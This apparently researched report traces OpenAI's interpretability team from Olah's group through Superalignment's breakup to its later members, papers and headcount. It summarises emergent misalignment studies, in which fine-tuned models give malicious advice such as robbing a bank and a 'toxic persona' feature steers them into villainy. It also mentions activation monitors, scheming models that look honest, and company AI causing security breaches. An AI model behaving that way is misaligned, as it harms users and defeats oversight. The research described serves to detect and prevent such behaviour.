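# OpenAI's interpretability team after Superalignment: size, leadership and members

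## Where did OpenAI's interpretability team come from?

OpenAI's interpretability team studies what happens inside a neural network and why the network produces a given output. OpenAI has had people working on this since at least 2018, though not in one continuous team. The first leader left in 2020. A later group became part of Superalignment, a team for controlling AI smarter than people, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 and dissolved in May 2024. Part of the present team came from what remained. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of the team's members, so anyone tracing the group has to rely on author lists, former members' statements and press reports.

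### What the researchers look for

A neural network such as GPT-4 converts text into numbers, does arithmetic on them in many successive layers of simple units called neurons, and produces a guess at the next word. Engineers design the training process, but nobody writes the rules that the trained layers follow, so even the people who built a model can't directly see why it gave one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer these computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as taking the network apart, guessing what each part does, and then testing the guess.

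A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, in practice a pattern spread over many neurons, that ideally stands for one recognisable concept. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as many features, with only a few active at once. They impose this limit because any given passage of text involves only a tiny share of the concepts a large model has learned.

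In May 2024, for example, researchers at OpenAI's rival Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude, and for about a day the company let the public use a version with that feature turned up. When the blogger Simon Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". This is decent evidence that the feature carries the concept of the bridge, since turning up a feature that was merely correlated with the concept would not bring the bridge into an answer about pelicans.

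### From Olah's group to Superalignment

Chris Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 until 2020, according to the Fortune profile *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In the Circuits project, his group looked for structured patterns of neurons that a person could understand. A circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that carries out one behaviour. The group also studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects text and images, and found neurons that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Dario Amodei, then a colleague, counts Olah among the first to try to study systematically how neural networks work inside. Both men were part of a group that left OpenAI in 2020 over safety concerns, and they co-founded Anthropic, where Olah still leads interpretability research.

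Some of Olah's collaborators stayed. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who had written Circuits papers with him, worked with eight co-authors on OpenAI's next large piece of interpretability research. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model (covered at the time in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*). GPT-4 read passages of text alongside a record of the neuron's activity, and wrote a short explanation of what activated the neuron. Then, using only that explanation, GPT-4 predicted how active the neuron would be on each word. The explanation scored higher the closer the prediction was to the neuron's real activity.

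The researchers ran this on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's post on the work, reported that just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or better. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". The method did worse on larger models, which are the ones people worry about. It also described only which text activated a neuron, not how that activity affected the rest of the computation. A neuron that responds to full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the explanation would be the same in both cases.

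According to the paper's credits, Cammarata had the original idea, William Saunders devised the scoring method and led the project with Jeff Wu, and Wu and Jan Leike managed the people on it. The contact address was an interpretability mailbox, so an interpretability unit evidently existed within OpenAI's larger Alignment team. Superalignment began two months after the paper, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. By Saunders's account, the Alignment team turned into Superalignment.

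Saunders says he joined OpenAI in 2021 and first worked on getting language models to spot mistakes in other models' output, then refined Cammarata's idea into the explanation method. He says OpenAI promoted him to manage a team of four, which tried to understand what features do while the model handles a particular prompt. This work led to *Transformer Debugger*, a free tool that Mossing, Bills and colleagues released on 12 March 2024.

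The Transformer Debugger was for questions such as why a small model outputs one token (a word or piece of a word) instead of another. Suppose GPT-2 completes "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The tool identifies the neurons, sparse-autoencoder features and other components that contributed to that choice, and traces the connections between them to help find circuits. It also shows machine-written explanations, like those from 2023, of what activates these components. A researcher can then intervene in the computation and see how the answer changes before writing any code.

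Saunders resigned on 15 February, before the release, but Mossing and colleagues still list him among eleven contributors, along with Leike, Wu, Cammarata, Henk Tillman, Tom Dupré la Tour and Leo Gao. The team of four included only the people Saunders managed, so it is consistent with the longer list. Wu also managed interpretability researchers, but it is unclear whether he and Saunders ran separate groups at the same time or Wu took over when Saunders left.

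### The end of Superalignment

On Tuesday 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI after almost a decade. Leike posted "I resigned" immediately afterwards, as Fortune (2024) reported the next day. A Fortune (2024) story of 21 May dates Leike's resignation to that Friday, probably because he published his reasons then. According to the same story, the company then told the roughly 25 remaining members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

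OpenAI's account differs slightly. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun integrating the work more closely with its research teams "weeks ago". If that is accurate, the reorganisation was under way before either leader resigned.

Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI had not put enough computing power into controlling systems smarter than people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that there was a lot more to do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety. Four months later Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He said he had resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI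 would make responsible decisions about AI able to do most human jobs. The complaint about resources carries some weight because two insiders made it, though both had already left by then.

The interpretability researchers who left did so over several months, and most whose destination is known kept working on AI safety. Leike had joined Anthropic by 30 May (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Joins Anthropic*). Saunders went to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and has since left (METR, *William Saunders*). Wu and Steven Bills, the first author of the 2023 paper, had left by late August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Sharkey and colleagues list Wu at Anthropic in January 2025.

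Cammarata's departure is harder to date. His last OpenAI interpretability credit is on the Transformer Debugger, released in March 2024, and by 2026 he was working with Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire says its staff includes "founding members" of OpenAI's interpretability effort but doesn't name them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that about 30 staff worked on the safety of very advanced AI before the departures and 16 after, according to Goldman's article. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers far more than interpretability. Kokotajlo also said that some former Superalignment members had moved to other teams where they could pursue similar projects. Gao, Dupré la Tour and Dan Mossing were among the interpretability researchers who stayed, and their names recur on OpenAI's later papers.

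### A paper from a team that no longer existed

On 6 June 2024, three weeks after the break-up, OpenAI published the largest result of the Superalignment period. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on the internal activity of GPT-4. A first-page note credits the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team".

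Gao was the primary contributor and did most of the engineering and the scaling experiments. Dupré la Tour, Tillman and Wu were core contributors, and Wu managed the core researchers. The other authors were Goh, Rajan Troll, Alec Radford, Leike and Sutskever. Leike and Sutskever had already left, so being listed as an author does not show that someone was still employed in June. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank David Farhi for supporting the work after Leike and Sutskever departed, which is a better clue to what happened next.

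The method goes as follows.

1. Run text through GPT-4 in pieces of 64 tokens and record the model's internal activity at a single point, five sixths of the way through its layers. For each token this gives a long list of numbers, x.
2. Subtract an offset b and multiply by a matrix W. The result is one score for every candidate feature (the paper says "latent"), 16 million of them in the largest run.
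3. Keep the k highest scores and set all the others to zero, so that z = TopK(W(x − b)). With k = 2, the scores 0.1, 2.3, 0.4 and 1.7 become 0, 2.3, 0 and 1.7.
4. Rebuild the original activity from the surviving scores: x̂ = Vz + b. Each column of the second matrix, V, is the direction of one feature.
5. Adjust W, V and b so that the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² shrinks, and repeat. The largest run went through 40 billion tokens.

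Step 3 is the main difference from earlier sparse autoencoders, which had no fixed k. Their training added a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, that grew with the total size of the scores, which discouraged the network from using many features at once. But the penalty also pulls every score towards zero, including those that should be large, and researchers have to tune λ by trial and error. Keeping exactly k scores, an idea from 2013 that Goh suggested using, avoids both problems. In the team's tests, reconstruction was also more accurate than with the standard design for the same number of active features, and the advantage grew with scale.

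A second problem with large autoencoders is that many features stop activating during training, or "die". Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die without countermeasures, and they cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. To keep features alive, they initialized W as the transpose of V and added a term to the error that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Only 7% of features were dead in the 16-million-feature run.

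OpenAI's public summary, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), shows a feature that responds to the idea that things, especially people, are flawed. It is active on both a programmer's remark that every software system has warts and a religious passage about misplaced hope, though the two share hardly any vocabulary. The autoencoders' error fell predictably as they grew, and larger ones also did better on most of the team's other measures, including how narrowly a feature affects the model's output. In GPT-2, switching off a single feature disturbed the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible next tokens, compared with about 60% for a raw channel of the model's activity.

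Estimates of how much of GPT-4 the features capture depend heavily on the measure used. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on the measure that was customary in the field at the time. Gao and colleagues reasonably leave that figure to a footnote, because the measure compares the reconstruction with deleting the activity altogether, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

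OpenAI acknowledged that many of the features had no clear pattern or were active on text unrelated to their apparent concept, and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. Gao had encountered a version of this problem in 2023 with a neuron that responded to "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" was too broad but still scored well. A full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. Passages of 64 tokens, or a few sentences, may also be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

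ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, still selected Gao and colleagues' paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for a talk in 2025. The limitation that most affected the researchers' next work was that an autoencoder finds features at one point in a model but doesn't show how the model computes them or uses them afterwards. In a forum discussion of the paper, one of the authors wrote that autoencoders of this type were "not exactly the right thing for finding circuits", and guessed that solving such problems would take a year or two. Gao had already done some early work on sparse circuits during the project, and he returned to the subject at OpenAI.

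## Who has led and staffed the team since 2024, and what did each of them do?

Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist, led OpenAI's interpretability team in late 2025 and had moved to Anthropic by May 2026. It is unclear who leads the team now. Leo Gao and Tom Dupré la Tour are the other two most prominent researchers in the team's published work. Gao trains small models whose workings people can trace, and Dupré la Tour looks for the features behind bad behaviour in large models.

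### Mossing's time as leader

Mossing writes in an undated profile for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, that he leads "the interpretability team at OpenAI". On 13 November 2025 MIT Technology Review described him as the leader of the "mechanistic interpretability team", in an article quoted by the blogger mishka_discord (2025). These are probably two names for one group, because in March 2026 OpenAI advertised for a researcher on "the Interpretability team" who would develop a research plan in mechanistic interpretability (*Researcher, Interpretability*, 2026).

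It is harder to tell when Mossing took over. Jeff Wu managed the core researchers on the sparse autoencoder paper of June 2024 and had left OpenAI by late August. Mossing was already working on interpretability by then. He is listed first on the Transformer Debugger, and Gao and colleagues thank him for discussions and feedback on the sparse autoencoder paper, though he isn't one of its authors. My best guess from these dates is that Mossing took over when Wu left or later, but the earliest dated statement that he led the team is the one from November 2025.

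Mossing's last dated OpenAI publication came out on 1 December 2025. He is fourth author of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published on 7 May 2026, which lists Anthropic as its only affiliation. He may have changed jobs well before the paper appeared. Wu is also an author. In the paper, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to rebuild the activity from the description.

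### The roster

Most of the names come from four OpenAI publications of 2025. In April, Tillman and Mossing (2025) published *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, which compared ways of using a model's internal activity to catch unsafe output. In June, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studied why training on bad advice can make a model malicious in general. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* in November, and Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025) published *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* in December.

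| Person | Documented role | Interpretability papers at OpenAI, from June 2024 | Latest dated evidence | Known later move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Mossing | Team leader | Tillman and Mossing; Wang and colleagues; Gao and colleagues, 2025; Dupré la Tour and Mossing | December 2025, byline | Anthropic, by May 2026 |
| Leo Gao | First author and contact on both papers about sparse models | Gao and colleagues, 2024; Gao and colleagues, 2025 | December 2025, own comments | – |
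| Tom Dupré la Tour | Research scientist, interpretability | Gao and colleagues, 2024; Wang and colleagues; Dupré la Tour and Mossing | December 2025, byline | – |
| Henk Tillman | Core contributor in 2024, first author in 2025 | Gao and colleagues, 2024; Tillman and Mossing | April 2025, byline | – |
| Gabriel Goh | Co-author | Gao and colleagues, 2024 | June 2024, byline | – |
| Achyuta Rajaram, Jacob Coxon, Soham Govande, Bowen Baker | Co-authors | Gao and colleagues, 2025 | November 2025, byline | – |
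| Miles Wang, Olivia Watkins, Alex Makelov, Ryan Chi | Core contributors; team uncertain | Wang and colleagues | June 2025, byline | – |

The evidence is strongest for the first three people. Dupré la Tour's undated MATS profile lists his job as interpretability research at OpenAI and describes him as a core developer of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, from 2015 to 2022. Gao calls the interpretability team his own in the comments discussed below. The only evidence for everyone else is a byline, and it is weakest for the last row. Wang and colleagues thank members of the "interpretability, frontier evals, and model safety research teams", so some of the authors may well have belonged to one of the other two teams. The paper's remaining authors, Samuel Miserendino, Johannes Heidecke and Tejal Patwardhan, aren't among its core contributors.

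So Tillman was still doing interpretability research in 2025. There is no comparable evidence for Goh. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues thanked him for discussions, but they thanked Chris Olah and others at Anthropic in the same sentence, so this doesn't show that he was still on the team, or even at OpenAI.

### Why bad advice produces a villain

The persona paper began with a discovery by Betley and colleagues, who had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on code with deliberate security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a behavior they called emergent misalignment.

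Wang and colleagues first checked how general the effect was. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Then they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the answers and tested each copy on 44 unrelated prompts. Training on incorrect answers in any of the fields made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

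The same thing happened when they trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a number and contains far less information than a full example of a bad answer, so the researchers suspected that the training was drawing on something already in the model. References to a "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the retrained models.

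To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activity from a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after the bad fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. Because a feature's activity can rise without affecting the model's answers, they then steered the model with each feature, adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity and grading the answers.

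Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. The researchers named the top one the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Some of these characters would give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them, including the rest of their behaviour.

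I find the causal part of this convincing because steering works in both directions, and an outside group has since found much the same in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

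The toxic persona feature could also give early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Retraining on just 120 or so examples of secure code brought a model trained on insecure code down to 0.1% misalignment, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

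The early warning is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had a grader that could recognise it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But they couldn't tell which of those 100 mattered without testing for the known behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this.

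OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features that bad advice had weakened most. Several of these represented a helpful assistant and helped cause good behaviour.

### Tracing an answer to a feature

Dupré la Tour and Mossing, who credit the work to a collaboration "with the Interpretability team", developed a method for finding the features that cause a behaviour using only one model. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires both versions, and it can miss these features because the ones that change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour.

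They take a prompt to which the model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and collect one answer of each kind. For each feature they then ask how much less likely the bad answer would become if the feature were set to its average level. Testing this directly would mean running the model again for each of about two million features, so they use an approximation:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

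In this formula, a is the model's activity at one token, ā is its average activity over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how a small change in the activity would change the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.5. Then δ = −(−0.5)(3) = 1.5, so resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by roughly 1.5. A feature scores highly only if it is active and makes the answer more likely. The researchers average δ over the prompt, subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one, and average the differences over many pairs.

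They tried this on two models. The first had learned inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned, and they used 35 pairs of its answers. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs. In both cases they steered with the top 100 features, and more of those features changed the behaviour than when they chose features by the older method.

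The same feature came first in both cases. It is most active on heated political writing, and the words most closely tied to it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The researchers call it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than steering with any other feature they tested. They don't explain the odd finding that one feature drives both malice and excessive agreement. The steering test matters because the formula is reliable only where the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's actual and average levels.

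Tillman and Mossing had worked on a related problem in April, comparing two ways to monitor a model. One is to ask the model whether a piece of text is unsafe, and the other is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity. They found that asking was reasonable if computing power was no constraint, but that probes could do much better given enough labelled examples. When little computing power was available at the time of use, probes that used sparse-autoencoder features beat probes that used the raw activity.

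### Models that people can trace

Gao and colleagues train models that are less tangled from the start, rather than trying to untangle finished ones. In an ordinary, "dense" network, nearly every possible connection between neighbouring layers is in use. After each training step, Gao's group keeps only the largest weights (the strengths of the connections) and sets the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

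The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when they froze the rest of the model at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

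The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. Later in the network, an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. When the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, the model still did the task almost perfectly. When they disabled circuits and left the rest of the model intact, performance collapsed.

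A second circuit provides better evidence that the researchers had understood something about the model. It controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If this explanation is right, the signal should weaken as the list gets longer, and the model should eventually close a nested list with only one bracket. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A wrong explanation could have fit the original examples, but it would have been unlikely to predict the mistake.

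These were easy cases, though. The researchers picked three tasks for close study because the circuits looked simple, and each circuit took one person about a day. They also acknowledge that freezing parts of the model at their average values is a lenient test. A stricter test, which lets the supposedly irrelevant parts take any value they have in ordinary text, was much harder to pass. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. The group began linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changing a feature in the first changes the second, but only for two simple tasks.

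Outside researchers have since used one of the models that Gao's group released. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the model's nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

### Practical or ambitious?

Mossing says in his MATS profile that he is most interested in "simple, practical interpretability approaches that are targeted at making models safer", while Gao wants to understand networks completely. The team never divided neatly between these aims. Mossing is the last author of the weight-sparse paper, and the persona paper thanks Gao, among others, for technical advice and infrastructure. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), Gao, Mossing and their co-authors call the sparse approach "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledge that mechanistic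 interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning.

In late 2025, Gao, posting as leogao, argued for pursuing a full understanding of models. He stressed that this was "just my personal opinion" and might not be the team's. His first reason is that researchers often can't tell what a model is doing from its outward behaviour, since a scheming model and an honest one may give identical answers. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know to check. His second reason is that future AI will probably look very different from today's, and researchers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

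One critic replied that full understanding is unattainable, because a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Aiming instead to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, runs into the same problem, since being certain of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that might overturn it. The critic saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to be more confident than practical methods allow. Understanding a network is also difficult in practice because when a researcher disables one part, others sometimes compensate.

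Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but he thinks it is worth trying because the benefits would be large and progress is measurable. He notes that in 2022 the best-known circuit in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His group can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. As he acknowledges, the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because his group built its models to be simple and the earlier researchers studied an existing model.

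The critic seems right about the largest models, and Gao and colleagues write that fully interpreting a frontier model with their method will be infeasible. But Gao is aiming for a smaller model. "Maybe within a few years, we could have a fully interpretable GPT-3," he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted by mishka_discord. He considers the figure of 100 to 1,000 times the computing power pessimistic because the group had put little effort into efficiency, and he says a model one GPT generation behind the frontier would still teach researchers a lot about how intelligence works.

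Even this is a long way off. In November 2025 the group was struggling to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. The practical work has the stronger record so far, because it has produced tools that find the causes of misbehaviour in models of GPT-4o's size. But it hasn't been shown to find problems nobody thought to look for, which worry Gao most.

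## How large is the team?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a headcount for its interpretability team. Based on author lists, the team probably had about eight members in late 2025, though anything from four to twelve is consistent with the evidence. Its current size is harder to estimate because Mossing has left, OpenAI has been hiring, and in November 2026 the company arranged for outside researchers to help with the same kind of work.

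Mossing gives no number in his MATS profile, and OpenAI mentions only "a highly motivated team" in its March 2026 advertisement. The last figure from an insider is Saunders's team of four, which covers only the people he managed before he resigned in February 2024.

### Counting authors

OpenAI's five main interpretability publications from June 2024 to December 2025 have 21 different authors. Only Mossing, Dupré la Tour, Gao and Tillman co-wrote more than one of them.

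| Publication | Date | Authors | Also on another of the five | Only on this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | June 2024 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Tillman and Mossing | April 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | June 2025 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2025 | November 2025 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Dupré la Tour and Mossing | December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The 2024 paper is a poor guide to who was on the team later. Leike, Sutskever and Wu had left by late August, and three other authors (Goh, Troll and Radford) do not appear on any of the four 2025 publications.

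That leaves the 15 people who published in 2025. Mossing, Gao and Dupré la Tour were on the team, and Tillman very likely was too. Counting the four people who worked with Gao and Mossing on sparse models brings the total to eight. Wang, Watkins, Makelov and Chi were core contributors to the persona paper, but it is uncertain which team they were on. Including them brings the total to twelve. The persona paper's other three authors have no known connection to the interpretability team apart from that paper.

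The team could easily have fewer than eight people. AI companies credit managers, temporary staff and colleagues from other teams as authors, and some of Gao's co-authors may be in those groups. The count also covers eight months, so if one researcher left and another replaced them during that time, it would include both.

It could also be too low. Engineers who build internal tools may never appear on a paper, and neither will researchers whose results OpenAI doesn't publish. New staff usually take months to publish anything. The Transformer Debugger, a tool rather than a paper, had eleven contributors in March 2024, more than any of the five publications in the table.

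### A small part of OpenAI's safety staff

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. An interpretability team of eight would be 4% of that, and the full range of four to twelve would be 2 to 6%.

Kolter's 200 include people who build guardrails, write policy for the models' behaviour and investigate misuse. The figure therefore can't be compared with Kokotajlo's estimate that 16 people were left working on the safety of very advanced AI in August 2024. The two figures differ mostly because the two men meant different things by safety, so the gap is almost no evidence of growth.

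Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gave a much lower estimate for the industry in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). She suggested that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called safety staffing "a rounding error" next to the money spent on making AI more powerful. A large airliner seats perhaps 300 to 500 people. If OpenAI alone has 200, that leaves only about 100 to 300 for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and everyone else, so Olson was probably using a narrower definition than Kolter. She also describes her estimate as rough.

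OpenAI's interpretability team is a small part of its safety staff. It is unclear whether the team is small compared with other interpretability teams, because there are no solid figures for those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Who OpenAI wanted to hire

In its March 2026 advertisement, OpenAI sought an experienced researcher who could also build software. It wanted at least two years of research engineering, and either a doctorate or research experience in a field such as machine learning. The new hire would publish research on how networks represent information, and build infrastructure "for studying model internals at scale". Because OpenAI expects these researchers to publish, author lists are a better guide to this team than they would be to a secretive one, but they miss infrastructure work.

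OpenAI also left open the choice between Mossing's practical approach and Gao's more ambitious one. It wanted someone to steer projects towards "demonstrable usefulness and/or long-term scalability". An undated version of the advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability*, offered $310,000 to $460,000 a year.

OpenAI was still recruiting interpretability researchers in December 2026, when its careers page listed 15 safety and alignment openings with titles beginning "Researcher", including one for interpretability. This is weak evidence about the team's growth, because a company can make several hires from one advertisement, or none.

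### The attempt to buy Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were investigating how the company's own AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. During this time, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, where Cammarata now works and Anthropic is an investor. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

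According to the blogger Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. The two companies then settled for a smaller arrangement. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from the inside.

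Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models. They will mainly monitor training runs, find the causes of faults and help with alignment. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Apollo has a more independent role. It will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and OpenAI can't have a finding removed just because it is unfavourable.

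Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right, because an assessor whose main audience is the in-house team does much the same job as that team. Apollo is sending six people for four months. If Goodfire sends about as many, OpenAI would temporarily have nearly twice as many people working on interpretability as it seems to have had in late 2025.

Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI decides what to share, such as training data, source code or partly trained models, based on what each assessment needs.

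### Cammarata's claim that networks are "already clean"

Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata had spent months re-examining the evidence that had persuaded him and many others that individual neurons were too confusing to study.

The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If this is right, the mix of concepts in a neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study anything else. Sparse autoencoders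 are meant to do this.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most of this was a misreading. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. In another famous circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

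He also retrained InceptionV1, with the same data and model size, using newer techniques that help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100% of those in the new version were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had more general neurons, such as one for cars where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Superposition should instead have made the smaller networks more tangled, since they have less room.

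Cammarata thinks that when a neuron in a language model seems to do unrelated jobs, most of them are offshoots of a single one. He followed one neuron through training. It first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that it combined unrelated things.

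Cammarata's main figures come from Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction separately. He estimates that about 90% of these directions have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In the 2023 project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. He says he found similar results to Qwen's in models with trillions of parameters.

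This would understandably appeal to Altman, especially after a summer of unexplained breaches. If Cammarata is right, OpenAI could study its existing models directly and use AI agents to run many experiments on them. It would have less need for sparse autoencoders and less reason to train costly weight-sparse models, so much of the internal team's work since 2024 would look like a detour.

Chris Potts of Stanford University says the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that Cammarata has given the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Both responses appear in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

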